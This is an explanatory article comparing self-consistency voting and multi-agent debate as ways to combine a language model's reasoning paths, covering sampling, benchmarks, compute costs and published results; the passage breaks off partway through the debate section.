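# Self-consistency and multi-agent debate as ways to combine a language model's reasoning paths

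## How several attempts at one question can be combined

A large language model answers a question by generating text one small piece at a time. It usually picks each piece partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly on one try and incorrectly on another. Researchers have looked for ways to combine several tries into one answer that is more reliable than a single try, without training the model further.

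Two of the best-known methods differ in whether one attempt can influence another. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced self-consistency, in which a model works through a question many times independently and the most common answer is used. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had several instances of a model, called agents, answer a question, read one another's answers and then revise their own. This is multi-agent debate. The word "debate" also has an older use in AI safety, for a proposal by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues in which models argue in front of a human judge, whereas Du and colleagues' procedure has no human judge.

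### Why the same model gives different answers

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers outside the field, describes the basic loop. The model predicts the next token from everything written so far, adds that token to the text and predicts again, until it produces a special end marker or runs out of room. At each step the network computes a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

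$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

The number $T$ is the temperature, which the operator sets.

The program uses these probabilities to choose a token. Under greedy decoding, the simplest rule, it always takes the most probable token, so the same question always yields the same text. Under temperature sampling, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 sharpens these to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and raising it to 2 flattens them to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Most systems also discard very improbable tokens before drawing, because one absurd token can spoil the rest of the text.

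Wang and colleagues sampled at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the model. *DoubtLess* (2026) gives a similar value, 0.6, as the recommended setting for the open model Qwen3 when it reasons. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), the programming interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google default to 1.0, and several leading models now reject any other value. Repeated requests to those models still produce varied answers, but users can no longer adjust how much the answers vary.

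Small chances of departing from the greedy text add up quickly over many steps. If the leading token has a probability of 0.9 at each of 50 steps, a random draw follows the greedy text throughout with probability $0.9^{50}$, or about one time in 200. Many departures are harmless changes of wording, but others change the method, because every later token depends on the earlier ones. For example, a solution that opens by locating a point on a map will continue differently from one that opens by adding up distances. Mistakes carry forward in the same way. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) observed in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that solutions from models of that time rarely recovered once they had gone off course.

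A model's chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps it writes before it states an answer. Writing these steps helps the model answer correctly. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a six-billion-parameter model to give only the final answer, its score on their word problems fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. In 2022 researchers had to include worked examples in the prompt to get these steps, but current reasoning models write them by default. A reasoning path is one sampled chain of thought together with its final answer, and self-consistency and multi-agent debate both combine several of these paths.

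### One problem, two procedures

One example from Wang and colleagues is a problem about a 60-mile bicycle trip. Henry stops first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between the stops. The second stop is at mile 45, so the answer is 25 miles. With greedy decoding, PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40, leaving out the last 15 miles. Two sampled paths from the same model reached 25, one by subtracting both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other by placing the second stop at mile 45 and then subtracting 20.

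Imagine that five independent samples end in 25, 40, 25, 45 and 25. (The path ending in 45 has mistaken the position of the second stop for the distance between the stops.) A small program finds the number after the words "The answer is" in each path and counts. There are three votes for 25, one for 40 and one for 45, so self-consistency returns 25. In symbols, with $a_1, \dots, a_m$ for the final answers of $m$ paths, it returns

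$$\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

the answer $a$ that matches the largest number of the $a_i$. People call this a majority vote, though strictly it is a plurality. Had the samples been 25, 25, 40, 45 and 5, the vote would still have returned 25, with two votes out of five.

A debate among three agents also starts with three independent attempts. Suppose agent A answers 25, agent B 40 and agent C 45. A vote now would be a three-way tie. The program copies the full written solutions of the other two agents into each agent's prompt and asks for a new answer. The request that Du and colleagues used for word problems tells the agent to treat the other solutions "as additional information". In the first round of revision, B's new solution takes the missing 15 miles from A's and reaches 25, while C repeats 45. In the second round, both solutions shown to C subtract the first 20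 miles. C now subtracts them too and reaches 25, so all three agents agree.

This run is an invented illustration, and A could instead have adopted B's answer of 40. The procedure also doesn't force the agents to agree. In *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling*, Yang, Yi and colleagues (2025) stop a debate on a mathematical problem as soon as all agents give the same answer, and otherwise take a majority vote over the last answers. Debates therefore often end with a vote.

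The two procedures use different information. A vote uses only the final answers, so a path with faulty steps counts as much as a sound one if both reach the same answer. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the model is asked whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States. The path gives slightly wrong population figures for the two Albanys it compares but correctly concludes that it is not.

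In a debate, agents can examine each other's reasoning steps as well as their final answers. Du and colleagues give an example in which two agents count the gems in a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent first answered 225 and the other 595, which is correct. On its second attempt, the first agent adopted the other's figure of 140 rubies but still miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. It reached 595 on its third attempt. A vote counts only final answers, so it cannot use a partly corrected solution like the one that ended in 560. Revision can also produce an answer that no agent gave at the start, whereas a vote can only return an answer that some path has already reached.

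Voting works only when a program can tell whether two answers match. A program can compare numbers and option letters directly, but free text needs a further test of whether two texts agree. For this reason, Du and colleagues left the majority vote out of the comparison when they had agents write short biographies.

### The test questions

Most of the evidence on the two methods comes from a few public question sets, or benchmarks. Cobbe and colleagues built GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps of elementary calculation. Du and colleagues added a simpler set of random arithmetic expressions, each with six numbers. Both call for an open numerical answer, which means the model has to produce a number and the question doesn't limit what it can be.

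The questions in the other sets have a few fixed answer options. *CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) contains 12,247 questions about everyday knowledge, written by paid online workers who were told to write questions that separate closely related concepts. StrategyQA, introduced in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021), has 2,780 yes-or-no questions designed to leave the necessary steps unstated, so that a solver must first work out what to look up. For the Challenge part of the ARC science questions, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, ran two simple programs, one based on text search and one on word association, over 7,787 school exam questions and kept the 2,590 that both got wrong. MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020),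 has the widest range, with 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law.

The sample questions here are lightly reworded.

| Benchmark | Sample question | Correct answer | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and splits them evenly among 16 people. How many does each person get? | 6 | Open number |
| Arithmetic expressions | 12 + 15 × 21 + 0 − 3 × 27 | 246 | Open number |
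| CommonsenseQA | Where along a river could you fill a cup just by holding it upright? (waterfall, bridge, valley, pebble, mountain) | waterfall | Five options |
| StrategyQA | Did Aristotle use a laptop? | no | Yes or no |
| ARC-Challenge | Which property of a mineral can you judge by sight alone? (luster, mass, weight, hardness) | luster | Usually four options |
| MMLU | How many numbers does the list 25, 26, …, 100 contain? (75, 76, 22, 23) | 76 | Four options |

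The form of the answer affects both how often a model can guess correctly and how its errors are distributed. Guessing alone gives 50% on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions and 25% on MMLU. If a model is right in 40% of its attempts at a question whose answer is an open number, the other 60% may scatter over five wrong values at 12% each, and a vote over many samples will pick the right one. If the answer is yes or no, the whole 60% falls on the single wrong option, which wins the vote.

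### What the attempts cost

Both methods use more computation than asking the model once, and a fair comparison has to give them the same budget. That budget can be measured in at least four units, and budgets that are equal in one unit may be unequal in another.

The simplest measure is the number of answers generated. A vote over $m$ samples generates $m$ answers. In a debate, every agent answers once at the start and once more in each round, when all agents read the others' latest answers and write new ones. Three agents with two rounds therefore generate 3 × (1 + 2) = 9 answers. Published round counts can be misread, because some authors also count the first answers as a round. Yang and colleagues do this, and Du and colleagues label the first answers "Round 1" in their illustrations. Counted this way, "three agents, two rounds" means six answers.

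The number of model calls, meaning separate requests to the model, usually equals the number of answers. In debates with many agents, however, Du and colleagues first had a model summarize the other agents' solutions, and these summaries required extra calls that produced no answers.

The two methods differ more sharply in the number of tokens they use. If a question takes 100 tokens and a written solution takes 200, not counting instructions, each sample in a vote reads only the 100-token question, while each revision in a debate reads the question, the agent's own last solution and the two other agents' solutions, which total 700 tokens.

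| | Vote over nine samples | Three agents, two rounds of revision |
|---|---|---|
| Answers generated | 9 | 9 |
| Model calls | 9 | 9 |
| Tokens written | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Tokens read | 900 | 4,500 |
| Steps that must wait for one another | 1 | 3 |

With the 6,300 tokens that the debate uses in total, a vote could draw 21 samples instead of nine. The difference in cost is smaller, because providers usually charge less for a token read than for a token written. The difference grows with the number of agents, since each of $n$ agents reads $n$ solutions in every round, so the total reading grows with the square of $n$. Eventually the solutions no longer fit into the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once. Du and colleagues used summaries because they reached this limit.

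The fourth unit is waiting time. All the samples in a vote can run in parallel, so with enough hardware the vote takes about as long as its slowest sample. Yang and colleagues point out that a debate runs in parallel within each round, but the rounds run one after another. A debate with two rounds of revision therefore takes roughly three times as long as a vote, unless the agents agree early and the program stops. Comparing the two methods at nine answers each somewhat favors debate, because its agents read more text and take longer to produce those answers.

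### How much there is to gain

The gain from combining attempts also cannot exceed the headroom, which is the share of questions that a single attempt gets wrong. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, a single greedy attempt by PaLM-540B solved 56.5% of GSM8K and 85.2% of ARC-Challenge, which left headroom of 43.5 and 14.8 percentage points. A five-point gain would have been about a ninth of the headroom on GSM8K and a third of it on ARC-Challenge. Raw gains are therefore hard to compare directly across benchmarks or between models of different strength.

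Part of the gap between these scores and 100% cannot really be closed. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of GSM8K problems contain errors serious enough to invalidate them. People scored 88.9% on CommonsenseQA and 87% on StrategyQA in tests run by the datasets' creators, which suggests that some of the official answers are open to dispute.

Leading models now score close to the maximum on these older benchmarks. In 2025, Yang and colleagues used GSM8K as their easy mathematical task, with MATH500, a set of competition problems, as a harder one and AIME, an American mathematics contest, as the hardest. Researchers still use the older sets to test smaller models. For example, *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) uses GSM8K, ARC-Challenge and MMLU, among others.

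## The case for voting

Self-consistency rests on Wang and colleagues' hypothesis that correct solutions to a problem tend to end in the same answer, even when their reasoning differs, while faulty solutions are less likely to agree with one another. If so, a program can find the right answer by picking the most common one, without judging any of the solutions.

To test this, Wang and colleagues prompted each model with a few worked examples, sampled many reasoning paths and counted the final answers.

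### Summing over reasoning paths

Counting answers is a way of approximating a sum. Let $q$ be the question, $r$ a chain of thought and $a$ the answer it ends in. The probability that the model ends in $a$, by whatever route, is

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_{r} P(r, a \mid q).$$

Statisticians call this marginalizing over $r$. The answer with the highest total probability can differ from the one the most likely path gives. Suppose the most likely path has a probability of 5% and is the only one that ends in 40, while 30 other paths, each with a probability of 1%, end in 25. A search for the most likely path returns 40, although the model is six times as likely to answer 25.

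No program can sum over every possible text, but sampling can approximate the sum. Each path is drawn with the probability the model gives it, so the share of samples ending in $a$ estimates $P(a \mid q)$. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes the vote as a Monte Carlo estimator, meaning one based on random draws. With more samples, the vote settles on the answer the model is most likely to give, which may not be the correct one.

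The sampling temperature changes the distribution that the vote estimates. In tests on open models, Li and colleagues found that a higher temperature made single samples less accurate but made the vote more accurate once they had drawn enough samples, often with the best result at a temperature near 1.0. With only a few samples, lower temperatures did better, because a flatter distribution takes more samples to estimate.

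A natural refinement is to give more weight to paths that the model itself rates as more probable. Wang and colleagues tried this with PaLM-540B. For a path of $K$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_K$, they used the length-normalized probability

$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log P(t_k \mid q, t_1, \dots, t_{k-1})\right),$$

which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Votes with these weights scored 74.1% on GSM8K, and a plain count scored 74.4%. The weights made so little difference because they were nearly equal: the model rated right and wrong solutions as about equally likely. More recent attempts at confidence weighting have fared no better, as Althoubi (2026) found in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*.

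Without the correction for length, the weighted vote fell to 59.9%. A raw probability multiplies one factor per token, so longer solutions tend to get much smaller weights. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 50-token path has nearly 200 times the weight of a 100-token path. Raw weights also count probability twice, since more probable paths already appear more often in the sample. The worst variant divided each answer's total normalized weight by its number of votes and scored 22.1%. That division removes the effect of the vote count, so an answer with one vote can beat an answer with 30.

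### The gains in 2022

Wang and colleagues tested Google's UL2 (20 billion parameters), LaMDA (137 billion) and PaLM (540 billion), and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 (175 billion). Each vote used 40 sampled paths, and they averaged the results over 10 runs. The baseline was one greedy path with the same worked examples in the prompt. The standard deviation of accuracy across runs was at most half a percentage point, so chance in the sampling cannot explain the gains.

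These are the results for PaLM-540B. The other tests in this section also use AQuA, a set of algebra word problems with five answer options.

| Benchmark | Form of answer | One greedy path (%) | Vote over 40 paths (%) | Gain (points) | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Open number | 56.5 | 74.4 | 17.9 | 41% |
| AQuA | Five options | 35.8 | 48.3 | 12.5 | 19% |
| StrategyQA | Yes or no | 75.3 | 81.6 | 6.3 | 26% |
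| ARC-Challenge | Usually four options | 85.2 | 88.7 | 3.5 | 24% |
| CommonsenseQA | Five options | 79.0 | 80.7 | 1.7 | 8% |

The vote helped most on the benchmark with open numerical answers, where wrong answers can vary the most. But the answer format doesn't fully explain the gains. StrategyQA has only two possible answers, yet the vote closed three times as large a share of the gap to perfect accuracy there as it did on CommonsenseQA.

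Stronger models often gained more from voting. On GSM8K, it added 3.2 points for UL2, which started at 4.1%, and 10.6 for LaMDA, which started at 17.1%. The newer GPT-3 version gained 17.9 points, rising from 60.1% to 78.0%. Voting helps little when a model almost never reaches the right answer. On a task of joining the last letters of four words, UL2 scored zero both without voting and with a vote over 40 paths.

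The gains also held when the prompt changed. Voting raised PaLM-540B's GSM8K score by between 16.4 and 17.9 points with each of three different sets of worked examples. With no worked examples, only a general request to reason, voting raised the score from 43.0% to 69.2%. Wang and colleagues also put random numbers into the reasoning in the examples given to LaMDA. This lowered LaMDA's greedy score from 17.1% to 14.9%, but a vote over 40 paths still reached 23.4%.

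Voting could also recover accuracy lost to chain-of-thought reasoning. On e-SNLI, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM-540B scored 85.8% when it answered directly and 81.0% when it reasoned first. Taking a vote over several reasoned answers raised the score to 88.4%.

These scores come from models released in 2022 or earlier. Newer models start so much higher that voting has less to add. In *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, Oh and Lee (2025) compared a single path with a vote over ten. For Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the vote raised GSM8K from 83.2% to 92.2% and CommonsenseQA from 74.9% to 79.4%. For the larger Llama 3.3 with 70 billion, it raised GSM8K from 95.9% to 96.9% and CommonsenseQA from 84.4% to 84.7%. With the larger model, voting closed about 24% of the gap to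 a perfect score on the word problems and 2% on the commonsense questions, so it still helps more on word problems, as it did with the older models.

### Other ways to use many samples

Voting could outperform a single reasoning path simply because it uses more computation, so Wang and colleagues compared it with other methods that generate several texts.

One of these is sample-and-rank, which draws the same number of samples but returns the answer from the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. With the older GPT-3 version, it improved on a single path, but by much less than the vote did. This fits the result on weighting, because picking the most probable sample gains little if the model's probabilities barely separate right solutions from wrong ones.

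Beam search looks for probable text more systematically. It keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial texts at each step and returns the most probable complete one at the end. Wang and colleagues compared beam search using 40 beams with a vote over 40 randomly sampled paths, both on UL2. Beam search scored 10.2% on AQuA against 26.9% for the vote, and 10.5% against 14.7% on MultiArith, a set of short arithmetic problems. With only one beam, it had scored 23.6% on AQuA, more than twice as much as with 40. Voting over the 40 beams raised the AQuA score to 24.2%, still below the vote over random samples, because beams tend to be near-copies of one another. However, UL2 is a poor model for this test, since guessing alone gives 20% on AQuA and even the best score is only slightly better than that.

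Reordering the worked examples in the prompt is another way to vary the reasoning. Wang and colleagues put the examples in 40 different orders, generated one greedy answer for each order and counted votes. On GSM8K, this raised LaMDA's accuracy from 17.1% to 19.2%, while voting over 40 sampled paths raised it to 27.7%. PaLM-540B reached 59.6% with reordered examples and 74.4% with sampling. Since both methods generated 40 answers, this comparison is the clearest evidence that variety in the reasoning produces the gain. The difference was smaller on ARC-Challenge, where LaMDA scored 57.0% with reordered examples and 59.8% with sampling.

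Different models can also vote, with one greedy answer each. PaLM-540B and LaMDA together scored 36.9% on GSM8K, far below PaLM-540B alone. But two models that disagree always tie, and if ties are broken by a coin flip, the expected score is the average of the two models' scores, which is 36.8%. We can therefore learn almost nothing from this result about voting among larger groups of different models.

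### The arithmetic of independent votes

The mathematics behind majority voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who applied it to juries in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each attempt is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. For an odd number $n$ of votes, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

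With $p = 0.6$ and five votes, the chances of exactly three, four and five correct votes are 34.6%, 25.9% and 7.8%, which add up to 68.3%. The same calculation gives the other entries.

| Chance that one attempt is right | 5 votes | 9 votes | 41 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68.3% | 73.3% | about 90% |
| 40% | 31.7% | 26.7% | about 10% |

As the two rows show, voting makes a model more reliable on questions it usually gets right and less reliable on questions it usually gets wrong.

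Voting works better when errors are scattered. If each attempt is right 40% of the time and the errors are spread evenly over five wrong answers, a vote among five attempts picks the right answer 57.6% of the time, with ties broken at random. That falls to 31.7% if all the errors fall on the same wrong answer.

*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) gives the general rule. If the right answer is the model's most likely one, the error of the vote shrinks exponentially as votes accumulate. The speed depends on the probability $u$ of the right answer and the probability $v$ of its strongest rival: in the long run, each further vote multiplies the error by roughly

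$$1 - (\sqrt{u} - \sqrt{v})^2.$$

This factor is 0.98 when the correct answer has a probability of 60% and the wrong answer 40%. In the example with five wrong answers, where the correct answer has 40% and each wrong one 12%, the factor is about 0.92, so the error falls roughly four times as fast. If a wrong answer is the most likely one, more samples make the vote more likely to select it. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) documents such cases.

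A vote needs more samples when the right answer has a smaller lead over the runner-up. According to *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025), a vote returns the right answer with probability at least $1 - \delta$ once the number of samples reaches $2\ln(1/\delta)/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is that lead. For 95% reliability, the formula gives 150 samples at a lead of 20 points and about 15,000 at a lead of two points. It overestimates the number needed, since fewer than 70 samples suffice for a 60–40 split, which is a 20-point lead. But the required number still grows with the inverse square of the lead, so halving the lead requires about four times as many samples.

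A benchmark score is an average over questions, so it shouldn't be used in the binomial formula as the chance of answering each question correctly. A score of 60% could come from a model with a 60% chance on every question, in which case voting would raise the score towards 100%. It could also come from a model that always solves six questions in ten and never solves the other four, in which case voting would change nothing. Real models fall in between. With 40 votes, PaLM-540B still got 25.6% of GSM8K questions wrong. Forty votes usually identify a model's most likely answer, so that answer was probably wrong on most of the questions it missed.

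The sampled paths are therefore independent only in a limited sense. For any one question, each is generated without access to the others, but they all come from the same model and share any misunderstanding it has of that question. As a result, voting can fail to correct a strong model's errors. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models questions from the American law school admission test and found that voting over five responses had no meaningful effect on their performance.

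### Agreement as a sign of confidence

A vote also shows how divided the samples were, without further sampling. Wang and colleagues found a strong correlation on GSM8K between accuracy and the share of paths that agreed with the winning answer. They proposed using low agreement as a sign of model uncertainty.

A more recent check, *Reasoning Consensus* (2026), groups 4,857 votes by their margin, which is the winning answer's share of the votes minus the runner-up's. The questions came from several benchmarks, including graduate-level science and formal logic.

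| Margin of the vote | Share of all votes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | 5.3% | 40.9% |
| Under 25 points | 13.6% | 49.6% |
| 25 to 50 points | 16.9% | 55.0% |
| 50 points or more, not unanimous | 40.2% | 74.3% |
| Unanimous | 24.0% | 87.4% |

Accuracy rises at every step, so the margin is useful for ranking answers by reliability, but even unanimous answers were wrong about one time in eight.

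### Why defenders prefer a plain count

Voting is appealing largely because it needs no training, labeled examples or second model. Before 2022, the best published GSM8K score was 55%. It came from a fine-tuned GPT-3 and a second model of the same size that Cobbe and colleagues had trained to check solutions. A newer version of GPT-3 reached 78.0% with voting and eight worked examples. That version was also a better model to begin with, so the comparison shows what a user could achieve without training, but not how voting ranks against a trained checker.

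Voting also needs no judge. A judge, whether a separate model or the same model in another role, has to identify a correct solution and may choose a fluent wrong one instead. A vote counts only the final answers, so the persuasiveness of the reasoning doesn't affect the result. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the paths can also all run in parallel.

Simple majority voting has proved hard to beat by much. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, point out that majority voting discards information, such as how similar the lines of reasoning behind an answer are. They drew 128 samples per question from a small model on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, and divided them into 16 groups. They then moved part of each uncertain group's vote to groups with similar reasoning, which raised accuracy from 40.7% to 42.2%.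 Choosing perfectly among the groups' answers would have reached only 44.7%, so the simple majority vote was already within four points of the maximum.

Asking the same model to think further changes little either. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave three open reasoning models 150 questions from 2025 and 2026 mathematics contests. A vote over 16 responses scored 78.4% on average. They then drew eight more responses from the same model and replaced the voted answer if enough of these agreed on a different one. They rarely replaced an answer when five or six had to agree, and never did when seven or eight had to.

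In the same experiment, at least one of the 16 responses contained the correct answer in 87.7% of cases, over nine percentage points more often than the vote selected it. So in 43% of the failed votes, at least one path had reached the right answer. A method that could recognize those paths would be more accurate than voting. To correct the other 57%, it would have to produce an answer that none of the 16 responses contained.

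Defenders of voting can also put the burden of proof on debate. As *Debate or Vote* (2025) sets out formally, a debate starts from the same first answers that a vote would count, so those answers could be put to a vote before the agents exchange any messages. A debate that beats a single attempt may owe its whole gain to that vote. To show that communication helps, a debate has to beat both a vote over its own first answers and a vote over the larger set of answers that could have been generated with the compute used for the later rounds.

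### Cost and the need for a fixed answer

Wang and colleagues listed computation as a limitation of their method and recommended starting with five or ten paths, because accuracy usually levelled off soon. Li and colleagues found the same levelling off on newer models. Averaged over ten temperature settings, the GSM8K score of the small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 65.4% with ten samples to 67.2% with 20 and 68.2% with 40. The stronger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose only from 90.8% to 91.4% over the same range. Programs can also stop sampling early once the answers agree.

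When a model already answers almost every problem correctly, even a small gain takes many more tokens. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) measured Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500. Its accuracy rose from 98% with one path to 99.6% with 15, using about 15 times the tokens. Voting eliminated most of the remaining errors, but the gain was at most eight problems.

The other limit Wang and colleagues stated is that voting needs answers from a fixed set, but they suggested it could extend to free text with a good measure of whether two texts agree. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) used the language model itself as that measure in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*. They put all the sampled responses into one prompt and asked the model to select the most consistent one.

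Where answers could be counted, selection was almost as accurate as counting. With eight samples from Google's PaLM 2-L, selection scored 90.2% on GSM8K, compared with 90.4% for counting. Counting wasn't possible on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, because the model wrote free-form answers. Selection raised the share of answers rated truthful from 62.1% with greedy decoding to 67.7%.

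The selecting model can miscount, however. Accuracy on GSM8K dropped with 16 responses in the prompt, and Chen and colleagues attributed this to the longer prompt and the model's imperfect counting. Loo also had a model choose the most consistent answer. The accuracy of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on MATH-500 peaked at around ten paths and declined slightly beyond 15. Loo attributed the decline to noise from the additional paths, but errors by the selecting model could also have caused it.

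Oh and Lee replaced the selecting model with a numerical comparison. They trained six special tokens that the program appends to each finished response. The model's internal values at those tokens summarize the response's meaning, and the program picks a response whose summary is close to many others. On six short-answer benchmarks with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, this method averaged 72.3%, about the same as an ordinary vote (72.2%) and higher than selection by the model (67.7%). It added at most 0.9% to the running time, compared with 7% to 18% for selection by the model. On long answers, such as computer programs and summaries, it scored 65.2, slightly above the 64.8 for selection by the model. Both extensions lose part of the original method's appeal, since one brings back a judge and the other requires training.

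## The case for debate

Voting uses only the final answer of each reasoning path, not the reasoning behind it, and cannot return an answer that none of the paths reached. Supporters of debate think that a model can do better by reading its attempts and reworking them. Du and colleagues compare this to a student in an exam who finds the area of a triangle by two methods and gets different results. The student checks both calculations for the faulty step and reworks the problem until the results match. In a debate, several copies of a model check and rework one another's solutions in the same way.

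Du and colleagues tested two predictions of this argument. A debate should beat a vote over the same number of generated answers, and it should lose most of that advantage when the agents see only each other's final answers.

### The protocol and its prompts

In the main experiments, the agents are three copies of GPT-3.5, and the program takes the majority answer if they still disagree after the last round. All agents get the same instructions, and there are no roles and no judge. The method does not need access to the model's internal probabilities.

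The revision prompts are short. For arithmetic, the agent is asked to use the other agents' opinions "carefully as additional advice". For MMLU, it is also asked to examine its own solution and theirs. Neither prompt includes a rule for when to change an answer.

The prompt's wording still affects how readily agents agree with each other. Du and colleagues compared a prompt that asks for an update "based off the opinion of other agents" with one that offers those opinions only "as additional advice". On GSM8K, 96.1% of GPT-3.5 agents agreed after three rounds with the first wording and 92.3% with the second. The second wording led to longer debates but more accurate final answers. In their 2023 preprint, they describe such prompts as making the agents more "stubborn".

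Du and colleagues suspected that training on human feedback makes models agreeable, and a comparison of two versions of a small Llama model supports this. On MMLU, debates always ended in agreement when the model had that training, and 74.3% of the time when it did not.

The treasure-chest problem shows that a repair can take more than one attempt. The agent that went from 225 to 560 to 595 first guessed the number of rubies and wrongly subtracted 35 when calculating the emeralds. On its second attempt, it corrected the rubies but again subtracted 35. On its third, it wrote only that it agreed with the other agent about the rubies and the total. The second attempt clearly used the other agent's reasoning. The third may have been a correction or a copy, and the transcript doesn't show which.

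### Results against a vote

The table gives GPT-3.5's accuracy in percent. In reflection, a single agent checks its own answer once. The biographies have no voting result because votes can't be counted over free-text answers.

| Task | One agent | Reflection | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions | 67.0 ± 4.7 | 72.1 ± 4.5 | 75.0 ± 3.9 | 81.8 ± 2.3 |
| GSM8K | 77.0 ± 4.2 | 75.0 ± 4.3 | 81.0 ± 3.9 | 85.0 ± 3.5 |
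| MMLU | 63.9 ± 4.8 | 57.7 ± 5.0 | 67.0 ± 4.7 | 71.1 ± 4.6 |
| Valid chess moves | 29.3 ± 2.6 | 38.8 ± 2.9 | 36.0 ± 2.8 | 45.2 ± 2.9 |
| Biographies | 66.0 ± 2.2 | 68.3 ± 2.9 | – | 73.8 ± 2.3 |

These figures come from the version published in 2024. The preprint gave the arithmetic vote as 69.0 ± 4.6, which made debate's lead look almost twice as large. In the published version, the vote uses six answers to match the number generated by three agents in "two rounds". Du and colleagues count the first answers as a round, so each agent revised only once. On arithmetic, the vote generated 564 tokens per question and the debate generated 548, not counting the solutions that the debating agents had to read.

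Debate scored highest on every task, but the samples were small. On GSM8K, the error bars match one standard error for 100 questions. The vote's interval runs from 77.1% to 84.9% and debate's from 81.5% to 88.5%, so they overlap, and debate solved just four more problems. Every method answered the same problems, so a problem-by-problem comparison could have been more sensitive, but Du and colleagues don't give one. They did repeat the test on two more sets of GSM8K problems, where debate beat the vote by 81% to 76% and 84% to 76%. If the three sets share no problems, debate solved 250 of 300 and the vote 233. Debate's lead is then 5.7 points with a standard error of about 3.2, which is suggestive but could still be chance.

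A larger test gives stronger evidence for debate. It compared ten agents that each revised once, generating 20 answers in total, with a vote over 50 answers. Debate beat voting by 96% to 92% on arithmetic, 89% to 85% on GSM8K and 71% to 67% on MMLU. On MMLU, voting scored no higher with 50 answers than with six. However, each difference is again only four questions in 100, and a ten-agent debate uses extra computation because the agents read each other's work.

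Debate also had an advantage with a stronger model, GPT-4. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a single agent scored 47%, a vote 45% and a debate 56%. But Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023) found in *Should we be going MAD?* that debate did not reliably outperform self-consistency and was more sensitive to its settings.

### Whether the reasoning matters

To find out what the agents were using, Du and colleagues ran debates in which each agent saw only the others' final answers.

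| Task | Vote (%) | Debate, answers only (%) | Debate, full solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions | 75.0 | 77.5 | 81.8 |
| GSM8K | 81.0 | 81.6 | 85.0 |
| MMLU | 67.0 | 63.0 | 71.1 |

Without the reasoning, debate barely beat a vote on the word problems and did worse than a vote on MMLU, where it scored slightly below a single agent. This is the most direct evidence that debate works by letting agents inspect steps. The differences are about as large as the uncertainty in each score, but all three are in the same direction.

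A second control tests whether the gain comes only from looking at the problem again. Du and colleagues combined several agents that each rechecked their own answer without seeing the others' answers. This group scored 76% on arithmetic, 80% on GSM8K and 65% on MMLU, about the same as an ordinary vote, so rechecking alone doesn't seem to explain the gain from debate.

### Right answers that no agent began with

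Supporters of debate care most about cases in which every agent starts out wrong and the group still ends up right. One example from Du and colleagues is the expression 23 + 19 × 22 + 22 − 7 × 9, which equals 400. One agent correctly reduced it to 23 + 418 + 22 − 63 but added the terms up to 460. The other counted the 22 twice and got 422. After reading each other's work, both answered 400. In its revision, the first agent called a harmless step in the other solution an error, but its own sum was now correct.

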